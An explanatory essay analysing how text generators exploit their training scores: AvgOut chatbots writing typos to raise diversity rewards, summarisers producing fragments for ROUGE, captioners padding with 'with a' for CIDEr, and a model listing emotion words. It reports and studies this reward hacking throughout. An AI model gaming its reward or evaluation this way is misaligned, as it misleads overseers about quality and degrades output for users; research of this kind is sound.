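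The chatbots may not have been able to produce new misspellings. In 2018, Niu and Bansal used a fixed vocabulary of about 20,000 whole words for most of their Ubuntu experiments and replaced all other words with a marker for unknown words. *AvgOut* does not specify the vocabulary its chatbots used. If it was similar, they could write only misspellings already in it, and most of those would be common ones that appeared in many ordinary sentences in their training data.

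### The admission, and the replies in print

Niu and Bansal explain that they needed human judges because "the model sometimes still cheats to gain higher automatic diversity score". They found that it tends to write words with typos because these are rarer than the correct spellings. They call this unavoidable with noisy data such as the Ubuntu logs, though they did not train on cleaner text to check. They conclude that without human evaluation they could not tell whether their models were good or "only look good because our metrics are exploited".

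Niu and Bansal were unusually frank to report the typos in a paper that proposes a new measure, but they give few details. They don't say which of the four models misspelled words, how often it happened or which words were affected. They also don't compare the number of typos before and after training with the measure, so their explanation that training for a higher score caused the typos is plausible but untested. In the abstract of the published version, they mention the human evaluation but not the typos.

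The paper refers readers to its sample replies for examples of the typos, but the samples do not clearly contain any. It prints replies to two conversations from each of seven chatbots, four of which are the new models. In the first conversation, about a disk error, the hybrid answers "I did that, but it says that it is not mounted", and the reinforcement learning model answers "thanks for the tip". MinAvgOut's reply ends with "I don't know how to do that", a longer version of the stock reply it was supposed to avoid. In the second, about Java, LFT writes "it says that the java version is not installed". All the words in these replies are spelled correctly, though some of the replies are dull or beside the point.

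The only non-standard spelling is in "i dont know how to do that". It comes from VHRED, an older chatbot that Niu and Bansal included for comparison and did not train with their measure. This is only one example, but chatbots can pick up misspellings from chat logs without being rewarded for them. To tell whether training with the measure increased typos, one would have to count them in the output of both the new models and the older ones.

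The full outputs would allow such a count, and Niu and Bansal promised in a footnote to release them along with all their code. However, Bansal's publication list links only to the paper and its citation record, while many neighbouring entries also link to code. Niu's GitHub page, WolfNiu, lists repositories for three of the pair's other dialogue papers but none for *AvgOut*. If the outputs never became public, other researchers cannot check how common the typos were.

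### Seven hundred ratings

For the human study, Niu and Bansal hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had to be in the United States and have at least 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They saw the replies in random order, so they could not tell which model had written each one. After discarding annotations from anyone who gave every model the same score, Niu and Bansal had 100 annotations for each of seven models.

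The workers rated each reply's plausibility, meaning whether it makes sense after the conversation so far, and its content richness, meaning whether it is diverse and informative. Separate ratings are useful because a stock reply is often plausible but contains no information. Niu and Bansal took both measures from *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018), which used a five-point scale. Niu and Bansal do not state their own scale, and they describe the study as a pairwise comparison although they report average scores. Those averages would fit a five-point scale.

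The comparison models were an ordinary sequence-to-sequence chatbot (LSTM in the table), the same kind of chatbot with Li and colleagues' mutual-information method (MMI), and VHRED, which adds a random element to each reply to make it less predictable.

The table includes two automatic measures besides distinct-1. Activity F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the technical verbs in a reply, such as "install" or "download", match those in the human reply. It is low for every model because a support question has many acceptable answers. Sentence variety, one of Niu and Bansal's own scores, is 1 minus the combined share of the 32 sentences that a model uses most.

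| Model | Distinct-1 | Sentence variety | Activity F1 | Plausibility | Richness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0074 | 0.545 | 3.30 | 3.46 | 2.62 | 3.04 |
| MMI | 0.0076 | 0.794 | 5.17 | 3.57 | 2.92 | 3.25 |
| VHRED | 0.0076 | 0.832 | 5.94 | 3.54 | 3.12 | 3.33 |
| MinAvgOut | 0.0082 | 0.902 | 6.83 | 3.62 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| LFT | 0.0056 | 0.928 | 7.55 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 3.65 |
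| Reinforcement learning | 0.0074 | 0.848 | 5.80 | 3.61 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
| Hybrid | 0.0074 | 0.916 | 8.05 | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.45 |

LFT had the lowest distinct-1 of all seven models, and its distinct-2 was also low, at 0.0301, barely above the ordinary chatbot's 0.0298. Yet people rated its replies the richest and the most plausible.

LFT does much better on sentence variety than on distinct-1. Its 32 most common sentences made up about 7% of its output, compared with about 45% for the ordinary chatbot. LFT seems to have formed many different sentences from a fairly small vocabulary. It may also have written longer replies, which would lower its distinct-1, but the paper does not report average lengths. Across the seven models, the rank correlation with human richness ratings is 0.86 for sentence variety and about zero for distinct-1. Seven models are too few to settle which score is better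 in general.

Niu and Bansal think LFT did well because nothing in its training discourages it from using the words people used. The results fit that explanation, since the reinforcement learning model, which is directly rewarded for rare tokens, came last of their four models. Its richness rating of 2.88 was below those of MMI and VHRED. Its poor results might be a sign of metric exploitation, but Niu and Bansal also note that reinforcement learning is usually harder to get working than ordinary training.

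They consider the hybrid their best model, citing its F1 scores and its balance between plausibility and richness. But the raters rated LFT higher on both qualities, and its two ratings were also closer together.

The other three new models, MinAvgOut, LFT and the hybrid, beat all three comparison models on both human ratings and on activity F1. The reinforcement learning model consistently beat only the ordinary chatbot. Its average rating was the same as MMI's and below VHRED's.

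Some of the paper's claims of statistical significance are doubtful. Niu and Bansal report that all but two of the differences between the human results are significant, but their two exceptions don't include the tie between MMI and the reinforcement learning model. VHRED and MMI differ on plausibility by 0.03, or three points in total over 100 ratings. Niu and Bansal also report that all four new models have significantly higher F1 scores than VHRED, but the reinforcement learning model's activity F1 is lower. The larger gaps look more solid, such as LFT's lead on richness of 0.35 over VHRED and 0.85 over the ordinary chatbot.

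### How much of the gain could be typos

The human ratings make it unlikely that the new models' whole advantage came from exploiting the scores. But they don't show how much typos raised the diversity scores, because nobody asked the raters about spelling. A worker who noticed "dont" could lower the plausibility rating or ignore the error. Niu and Bansal also note that such workers are usually not Ubuntu experts. Support chats are full of strings like "fdisk" and "nvidia-glx", so a non-expert could easily mistake a garbled word for a command, or even count it as extra information.

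Training with the new measure hardly changed distinct-1. The reinforcement learning model and the hybrid both scored 0.0074, the same as the ordinary chatbot, and MinAvgOut scored 11% higher. So typos didn't raise distinct-1 dramatically, though longer replies could have hidden a modest rise.

The models differed more in how often they used their most common words. The 32 most frequent tokens made up about 69% of the ordinary chatbot's output, 67% for both LFT and the reinforcement learning model, 60% for the hybrid and 57% for MinAvgOut. Misspelling common words would lower this share, but so would using a wider range of good words. Typos are unlikely to explain all of MinAvgOut's 12-point drop, because roughly one token in eight would have to be misspelled. Raters would probably have noticed that, yet they found MinAvgOut's replies slightly more plausible than the ordinary chatbot's.

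MinAvgOut's activity F1 was also double the ordinary chatbot's, which suggests that it spelled most technical verbs correctly, since a misspelled one would probably not match. But F1 doesn't detect misspellings of words like "the" and "you", and those misspellings raise the diversity score the most.

To measure how much of the new models' lead in diversity scores came from typos, someone with the outputs could correct every misspelling, in the ordinary chatbot's replies as well as the new models', and recalculate the scores. Any drop in the lead would be the part that came from typos.

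## Why noisy training text makes the typos hard to avoid

Niu and Bansal called their chatbot's typos unavoidable with noisy data such as the Ubuntu chat logs. This is true only if the logs contain enough misspellings for a chatbot to learn them and there is no practical way to stop it from writing them. The first condition is almost certainly met, but the second is much more doubtful.

### Chat logs, subtitles and tweets

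In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) extracted 930,000 conversations, about 100 million words in all, from public chat rooms. People typed these messages in real time, sometimes with 20 conversations going on in the same room. Lowe and colleagues released the text without cleaning it further.

Dong and Huang (2018), in *Enhance word representation for out-of-vocabulary on Ubuntu dialogue corpus*, counted 823,057 different tokens in the second version of the corpus. Only 22% of them were in GloVe, a large ready-made vocabulary that represents each word as a list of numbers. Many of the roughly 640,000 unknown strings are not errors. Dong and Huang mention "ctrl+alt+f1" and "/dev/sdb1", and *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) lists commands, software packages and websites among the unknown words. The 22% found in GloVe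 are not all correct either, because its vocabulary comes from web pages, which contain misspellings.

*Towards a single proposal is spelling correction* describes a test on a much smaller collection, 39,733 words of text with genuine errors, of which 369 were misspellings that did not form another real word. That is about 9 in every 1,000. At the same rate, the Ubuntu logs would contain more than 900,000 such misspellings, though the rate for hasty chat could be quite different.

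Researchers also call film subtitles noisy, but often for reasons other than spelling. *OpenSubtitles2016*, by Lison and Tiedemann, describes a collection of 2.6 billion subtitle sentences in 60 languages. Some of its spelling errors come from software that reads text off images, and Lison and Tiedemann corrected errors of this type automatically. *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, by Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), calls the subtitles noisy because one line often doesn't answer the line before it, for instance when the scene has changed. When people rated a sample of line pairs as dialogue, which doesn't measure spelling, they judged only about half acceptable and over a quarter clearly unacceptable.

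Twitter text also contains deliberate misspellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow". Han, Cook and Baldwin (2013), in *Lexical Normalisation for Social Media Text*, call the site "notoriously noisy". They needed a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, to tell non-standard spellings from other unknown words.

### Rare one by one, common together

Counting the words that occur only once is a simple but unreliable way to estimate the number of errors. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) compares *Wall Street Journal* articles with a similar amount of text from Wikipedia. In the newspaper, 65% of the 44,035 different words occurred once, compared with 51% of 88,078 in Wikipedia, where more spelling errors were expected. One likely reason is that an encyclopedia repeats a new name or idea while explaining it.

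Some of these one-off words are errors even in carefully corrected text. *Words ranking and Hirsch index for identifying the core of the hapaxes* (2020) checked suspected typos in presidents' speeches one at a time in several dictionaries, but a few typos remained among the words that occurred only once in a speech.

Errors end up among the rare words because there are so many ways to mistype a word. Someone can drop a character, add one, replace one or swap two neighbours. With 26 letters, a hyphen and an apostrophe to choose from, *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* gives the number of possible single slips in a word of *n* letters as

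$$57n + 27$$

which comes to 198 for "the" and 426 for "install".

If "the" makes up 5% of the 100 million words in the Ubuntu logs and people mistype it once every 200 times, the logs contain 25,000 misspellings of it. Spread evenly over 198 forms, each form would occur only about 126 times, or once for every 40,000 correct uses. In reality, a few slips such as "teh" would account for most of the errors, but a chatbot trained on these logs would still have many rare misspellings to choose from.

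### Why the most probable text has no typos

Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, uses a simple example to show how errors affect a model that has learned its training text perfectly. Take a well-written text of *N* sentences and add a typo to each sentence with a small probability *p*, independently of the others. The text will contain *Np* typos on average, and the chance that it contains none is

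$$(1-p)^N$$

With 100 sentences and *p* = 0.05, the average is 5 typos, and only about 0.6% of texts are clean.

Yet the single most probable text has no typos. If each sentence has 200 equally likely misspelled versions, they share the 5% between them, so each misspelled version has a probability of 0.00025. The correct version has a probability of 0.95, 3,800 times as high.

A model that had learned these proportions exactly would therefore make typos at the same rate as its training text if it wrote by sampling tokens at random. It could avoid them by searching for the most probable text, but the result would be dull. Yoshida shows this with four-word sentences in which each position has a 10% chance of holding one common word and a 1% chance of holding each of 90 rare words. About 66% of the sentences contain only rare words, but the most probable sentence contains the four common words.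 Early chatbots answered "I don't know" for much the same reason.

The mathematics is the same in both examples, although readers would welcome the rare words in only one. Yoshida concludes that one cannot tell from a model's probabilities alone whether a word is improbable because it adds information or because someone misspelled it. The rewards in *AvgOut* have the same limitation.

Searching for the most probable text can also go wrong. In Europarl, a collection of translated parliamentary proceedings, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the German sentences had an empty English translation. If a sentence has more than 256 equally good translations, each has a probability below 0.39%, so the most probable translation is empty. Eight or nine choices between two equally good wordings are enough to produce that many.

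### GPT-2 made fewer typos than people

A model trained on noisy text can make fewer typos than the people who wrote it. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, studied GPT-2, an early large language model trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. They found 754 typos among the words in its output that had never appeared in its training text. Of these, 706 were spacing or punctuation errors, some caused by the researchers' own text-splitting software, and only 48 were misspelled words, such as "efforteless" and "oceansic". The same search turned up far more typos in human writing from the same source. McCoy and colleagues suggest that people have more chances to slip because they type letter by letter, whereas GPT-2 writes in larger pieces.

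The comparison probably makes GPT-2 look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out any misspelling that the model had seen in training. McCoy and colleagues found that the training text contained wrong forms, such as "becomed", of all 92 basic irregular verbs in English. They also let GPT-2 choose only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, which excludes most rare errors. When they changed the settings to produce more new word sequences, the quality of the output fell, at least as measured by how well another language model could predict it.

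GPT-2 was not trained with a reward for diversity. A model learns misspellings from noisy training text, and a diversity reward can train it to use them more often than people do. The table shows the combined effect as the average number of sentences with a typo per 100 sentences, in a simplified case where training for diversity multiplies the odds that a sentence contains a typo by a fixed factor.

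| Typos in the training text | No diversity training | Odds multiplied by 3 | Odds multiplied by 10 | Odds multiplied by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences in 100 | 5 | 13.6 | 34.5 | 61.2 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the diversity reward is weak, removing nine-tenths of the errors from the training text cuts the typos in the output by nearly nine-tenths. But a reward that multiplies the odds of a typo by 10 brings typos almost back to their original level, even though few errors remain in the training text. Cleaning therefore helps most when the reward is weak.

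### Spell-checkers and word lists

Cleaning the Ubuntu logs by deleting every word a spell-checker doesn't recognise would also remove "fdisk" and "partman", two programs for dividing up a disk, along with usernames and slang. A support chatbot trained on the remaining text would not know the commands its users need.

Correcting words is safer than deleting them but harder to automate. In the test on genuine errors in *Towards a single proposal is spelling correction*, the spell-checker ispell suggested more than one correction for 158 words, averaging between six and seven each. For another 150 words, mostly names and foreign words, it suggested none.

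A longer word list would include more of the correct words, and for Ubuntu one could add the names of its commands and packages. But it would also hide more errors, because some slips turn one real word into another, as when "from" becomes "form". *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* reports an estimate by Peterson that up to 16% of single slips in running text do this when the list has about 370,000 words. The 100,000 most frequent words account for 13 of those 16 percentage points, so extending the list beyond them hides few additional errors. These hidden errors also do less harm here than in ordinary proofreading, because a chatbot gains little diversity from a common word like "form".

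When Lowe and colleagues tested their own models, they replaced names, web addresses and file paths with general tags, which removes many harmless rare strings before anyone looks for errors. But a chatbot then learns to write a tag where the user needs an actual path.

One could also correct only the words on a list of known misspellings, which would leave "fdisk" alone. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) built such lists from corrections people made to Wikipedia. The English list has 9,370 entries. It covers only pairs of words that differ by one added, dropped or replaced letter, so it would include "instal" but not "insatll", which swaps two letters. Some entries in the other languages are real words. In one French example, "veut" stands in for "veux", but both are correct forms of the verb "to want", so replacing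 every "veut" with "veux" would create new errors.

### Dropping the rarest words

Many researchers remove words that occur only a few times. *A Bi-Encoder LSTM Model For Learning Unstructured Dialogs* (2021) describes a version of the Ubuntu corpus that keeps only the 91,620 words that occur at least five times. Such a limit removes most one-off typos, but it also removes good words. In the *Wall Street Journal* sample, even a minimum of two occurrences would delete about 28,600 of the 44,035 different words.

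The most common misspellings stay in the vocabulary. If "the" occurs 5 million times in the Ubuntu logs and people type "teh" once for every 10,000 of them, "teh" occurs 500 times. By Zipf's law, that would make it roughly the 10,000th most common word, frequent enough for a vocabulary of 20,000. A higher minimum frequency would exclude "teh", but it would also exclude thousands of correctly spelled words. The chatbot would then be less able to vary its replies, which was the point of training it for diversity.

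### Filters that look for other faults

Other methods remove whole lines of dialogue instead of single words. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) aims to remove stock phrases by measuring, for each line, the entropy of the lines that came before or after it. A line that always has the same reply scores 0, and one that has two different replies equally often scores 1. The simplest version of the filter removed lines that scored above 1. In the paper's main data set of everyday conversations, about 87% of lines scored 0.

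This filter could increase the share of misspelled lines. "I don't know" follows many different messages, so it has high entropy and the filter removes it. A one-off "I dont knwo" follows only one message, so its entropy is 0 and the filter keeps it. Csaky and colleagues also tried grouping similar lines before measuring entropy, and one group includes "hib . how are you ?" among several ordinary greetings. Removing that group would also remove the apparent typo, but only because the line is a stock greeting.

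Akama and colleagues wanted to remove replies that do not fit the line before them. They scored each pair of lines on whether it contains phrases that often go together, such as "why" and "because", and on whether the two lines share a topic. On 200 pairs, the correlation between this score and human ratings was 0.38. A reply with "becuase" might score slightly lower, because the method uses only phrase pairs that occur together at least 200 times. But it could still score well if it is on topic, and would then beat a correctly spelled reply about something else. Both filters may improve a chatbot's replies, but the spelling would still need to be corrected separately.

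### Misspellings that nobody wrote

A model that writes in pieces of words can misspell a word even if its training text is clean. For example, McCoy and colleagues found 48 misspelled words in GPT-2's output, none of which occurred in its training text. Cleaning the text would remove errors that the model can copy, but the model could still combine correct pieces wrongly. GPT-2 seldom did so without a diversity reward, and McCoy and colleagues did not test how often it would with one.

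The makers of large language models may also want to keep some noisy text. *The Pile* (2021), a large collection of training text for language models, includes Ubuntu chat logs because live chat has a spontaneity that other social media lack. Models also have to understand people who misspell words. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues put real typos into test questions for nine models and found that average accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. On an English test of whether one sentence follows from another, with about one word in seven altered, the most robust model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.0%. They suggest that this model was the most robust because it was trained on the most text. They did not measure how often models produce typos.

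A model can learn one of these abilities without the other. Developers could correct the replies in a chatbot's training data and leave the users' messages as typed. The chatbot would still be trained on messages containing "insatll" but would learn to write "install" in its replies.

### Whether the typos were unavoidable

If a chatbot writes only whole words, cleaning its vocabulary is easier than cleaning 100 million words of chat. Most of Niu and Bansal's earlier Ubuntu chatbots had a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. Someone who knew Ubuntu and spent three seconds on each word could read through such a list in about 17 hours, keeping "fdisk" and striking out "teh". The chatbot then could not write any of the malformed words, whatever its reward. So if the *AvgOut* chatbots had a vocabulary like this, their typos were avoidable with modest effort, but if they wrote in pieces of words,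 the typos would have been much harder to rule out.

Even with the malformed words removed, the chatbot would still be rewarded for replacing common words with rare ones. It might use correctly spelled words that don't quite fit, or add the name of a command unrelated to the question, and a spell-checker would not catch either.

An experiment with four chatbots could show how much of the misspelling comes from the noise and how much from the reward. Two would learn from the original logs and two from a corrected copy, and one of each pair would have the diversity reward. If the noise alone caused the misspelling, the two chatbots trained on the original logs would misspell words equally often.

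## Goodhart's law, and other scores that text generators have exploited

A diversity reward that leads a chatbot to misspell words is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation, made about monetary policy, that a pattern found in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's modern form to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

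### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. Its examples are mostly about wind speeds and school tests. The last column of the table applies the paper's definitions to diversity scores.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors in the score | The chatbot with the highest distinct-1 out of 20 may owe its place partly to a lucky sample of replies |
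| Extremal | The score and the goal stop moving together at extreme values | Slightly rarer words make replies livelier, but a very strong push towards rare words produces gibberish |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing the goal | Informative replies often contain rare words, but adding a rare word does not make a reply informative |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure | A developer who wants to top a ranking chooses settings that inflate distinct-1 |

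Niu and Bansal do not mention Goodhart's law in *AvgOut*, so classifying their chatbot's typos under this scheme is a matter of interpretation. The causal variant fits best, as it includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. For example, a teacher who changes test scores does not improve the students' learning. Similarly, misspelling "install" adds a new word to the count without changing the content of the reply.

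The extremal variant of Goodhart's law probably contributes too. If chatbots with ordinary training make only a few typos, a researcher can compare their diversity scores without worrying about spelling. Training for diversity can produce a chatbot that makes many more typos, which then account for much more of its score.

The adversarial variant fits less well because it requires an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, knowing that the authorities wanted fewer cobras. A small chatbot from 2020 had no such knowledge. Gao and colleagues thought even the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies.

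*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to handle, since researchers can use statistics to estimate how far to discount a high score. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the score and the goal changes abruptly, and tests on typical outputs don't reveal the change beforehand.

### Noise and cheap typos

In the simplest model of the law, an output's score is its true quality plus random noise. Let the quality and the noise be independent, with bell-shaped distributions that are centred on zero and equally wide. The expected quality of an output with score *s* is then

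$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}} = \frac{s}{2}$$

An output that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, because on average half of its score is luck. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this formula.

Selecting outputs by such a score still improves quality, but the winner's quality is on average lower than its score. The best-scoring of 20 outputs has an average score of 2.64 and an average quality of 1.32, measured in standard deviations of quality. With 1,000 outputs, the winner's average quality rises to 2.29. If the score had no noise, the best-scoring of 20 outputs would have an average quality of 1.87.

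The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error and finds only a weak form of the law when the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law, which makes huge values much more likely, and quality has a thinner tail, higher scores among the top scorers can tend to go with lower quality.

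Pombal and colleagues also used selection in their translation experiment, picking one of 20 candidates by the quality score COMET. The chosen translations scored lower on two older measures than translations made by taking the most probable word at each step. The bell-curve model does not predict a fall, but translations made that way may be better than a typical random candidate, so the fall alone doesn't show that selecting by COMET made the translations worse.

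Noise alone does not explain why a chatbot would make more typos as training pushes harder. A second model, with invented numbers, gives the chatbot two ways to raise its score. It can add *g* good rare words or *t* typos, each worth one point. Training settles on the amounts that maximise

$$P(g + t) - \frac{g^2}{2} - 2t - \frac{t^2}{4}$$

where *P* is the strength of the diversity reward and the other terms are costs. The first good words are almost free, but each further one is harder to fit in. A typo costs 2 from the start, because ordinary training discourages it, but the cost of further typos rises only half as fast, since almost any word can take one. Quality goes up by one for each good word and down by one for each typo.

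| Strength of the reward | Good rare words | Typos | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 |

Up to a strength of 2, the score matches quality perfectly, and someone who tested the score only in that range would have no reason to distrust it. Beyond 2, the score rises faster than before while quality falls. If typos were an easier way to raise the score than good words from the start, as they may have been in the Ubuntu chat logs, quality could fall as soon as the reward had any effect.

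### What a penalty for drifting can prevent

Developers often train large language models on a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because it makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x) \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(x)}$$

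Here *x* runs over everything the model could write. *D* is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new model often writes things that the original almost never wrote.

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when training on a reward model goes too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its judgements on about 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded how the large one scored the results.

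The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the score that the language model was optimising went on rising. When the researchers simply picked the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With reinforcement learning the curve had a different formula but also rose and fell.

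They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The regressional variant can't explain the fall, because under the bell-curve model quality always rises with the score.

Adding a drift penalty to the reinforcement learning had the same effect on the large model's score as stopping the training earlier. For a given amount of drift, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty of the right strength can keep a model from going past the peak, but it penalizes good and bad changes alike because it measures only how much the model has changed.

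The penalty would also discourage random junk far more than common typos that the original model had picked up from people. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, the original model writes "install" 99 times in 100 and "instal" once. Moving one percentage point of probability from "install" to "instal" produces a drift of about 0.004. Moving it to "planetarium", which the original model might write once in ten million times, produces a drift of about 0.105, or 27 times as much.

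Kwa and colleagues prove that a drift penalty can fail badly if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. Suppose that ordinary answers get about 1 point and one junk answer mistakenly gets a million. The original model writes the junk answer once in a billion answers. If the new model writes it once in a thousand answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises to about 1,000, though 999 answers in 1,000 are no better. The drift is only 0.013, about a fifteenth of the drift from picking the better of two answers each time.

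If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can in principle reach any average reward with almost no drift from the original model and no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on drift can raise quality as high as desired. Kwa and colleagues note that in practice the errors are probably not independent of quality, and that training may not find the catastrophic solutions even where they exist.

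They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, but the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring junk found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while causing a drift of more than 13.

A diversity score such as distinct-1 can't produce a huge reward of this type, because it never exceeds 1, and the reward in *AvgOut* has the same ceiling. But a chatbot can still accumulate small gains from many typos. The reassuring result for light-tailed errors doesn't apply here, because a typo raises the score and lowers quality at the same time, so the error is not independent of quality. A reward of one divided by a word's frequency would be riskier. It would give 20 points for a word that makes up 5% of the text and a billion for a string that occurs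 once in a billion words.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how far training can raise the odds of any single action, instead of penalising average drift from the original model. Under a tenfold limit, the junk answer above could go from once in a billion to once in a hundred million, which is still too rare to be worth exploiting. But a typo that the original model wrote 1% of the time could still rise to about 9%.

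### Summaries that scored well and read badly

The clearest early case in text generation comes from a summariser. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a summary written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compares three ways of training a network to summarise news articles: ordinary training on human summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the only reward, and a mix of the two. Five people rated the summaries of each of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

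| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest score and the worst ratings on both questions. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race starts with two good sentences and then continues with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Yet this summary scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the model with ordinary training and 44.00 for the mixed one. ROUGE counts the matching words in the fragments whether or not they form sentences.

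The choice of score affected what went wrong. The reward in these experiments was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match in the same order. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric amplified ROUGE's flaws. The paper's summariser was trained on a learned metric that gave ROUGE-L less weight, and human raters found its summaries significantly more relevant.

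### Captions that ended in "with a"

Image captioners also exploited CIDEr, a score that compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same picture and gives less weight to common phrases. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) used CIDEr as a reward and found that the method produced trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" if the reward did not count the marker that ends a caption as a word.

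*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) later reported these fragments too. A model trained on CIDEr ended 46.4% of its captions with a phrase like "with a" or "on a". One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, when the average was around 100. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) explains that CIDEr penalises short captions and gives little weight to common phrases, which a captioner can therefore use as padding.

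Guo and colleagues then removed the endings and recalculated the scores for two captioners, a basic one and one with attention, which lets the model focus on different parts of the picture as it writes.

| Captioner | CIDEr with ordinary training | CIDEr after training on CIDEr | The same captions without the endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

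Nearly half of the gain from training on CIDEr came from the meaningless endings. This calculation doesn't measure whether readers would notice the rest of the gain.

The researchers got rid of the endings by restricting which words the captioner could choose during training. Each new word had to complete a sequence of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the human captions. In 1,000 comparisons, people preferred the restricted captioner 400 times and its rival 251 times, and called the rest ties. The rival nevertheless had the higher CIDEr score, 105.7 against 102.0. The restricted captioner's captions were also more original, as about 78% of them did not occur in the training data, compared with 59% of its rival's.

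Text generators can also exploit scores that check meaning. SPICE compares the objects and relationships in a caption with those in human captions and largely ignores grammar. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) found that training on SPICE alone produced long captions full of repeated phrases. For a picture of a fire engine, the model wrote "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and mentioned the street twice more before the caption broke off. SPICE matched human ratings better than older scores did, but that result came from captions that had not been optimized for SPICE.

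Rewards can also affect diversity. *Describing like humans* (2019) found that giving CIDEr more weight in training made captions more accurate but less varied. It also tested a retrieval reward, which favours captions that help pick out the right picture from others. When this reward had too much weight, the model repeated distinctive words, because those words counted most. Something similar happens when a diversity reward favours rare words, although the words repeated here were real.

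### Emotion words for extra points

Newer models exploit scores too. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal language model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. The score groups words by meaning, so "happy" and "joyful" can count as the same answer. Adding synonyms doesn't change the score, but each word with a new meaning might match a correct label. During reinforcement learning, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words, which Lian and colleagues call reward hacking.

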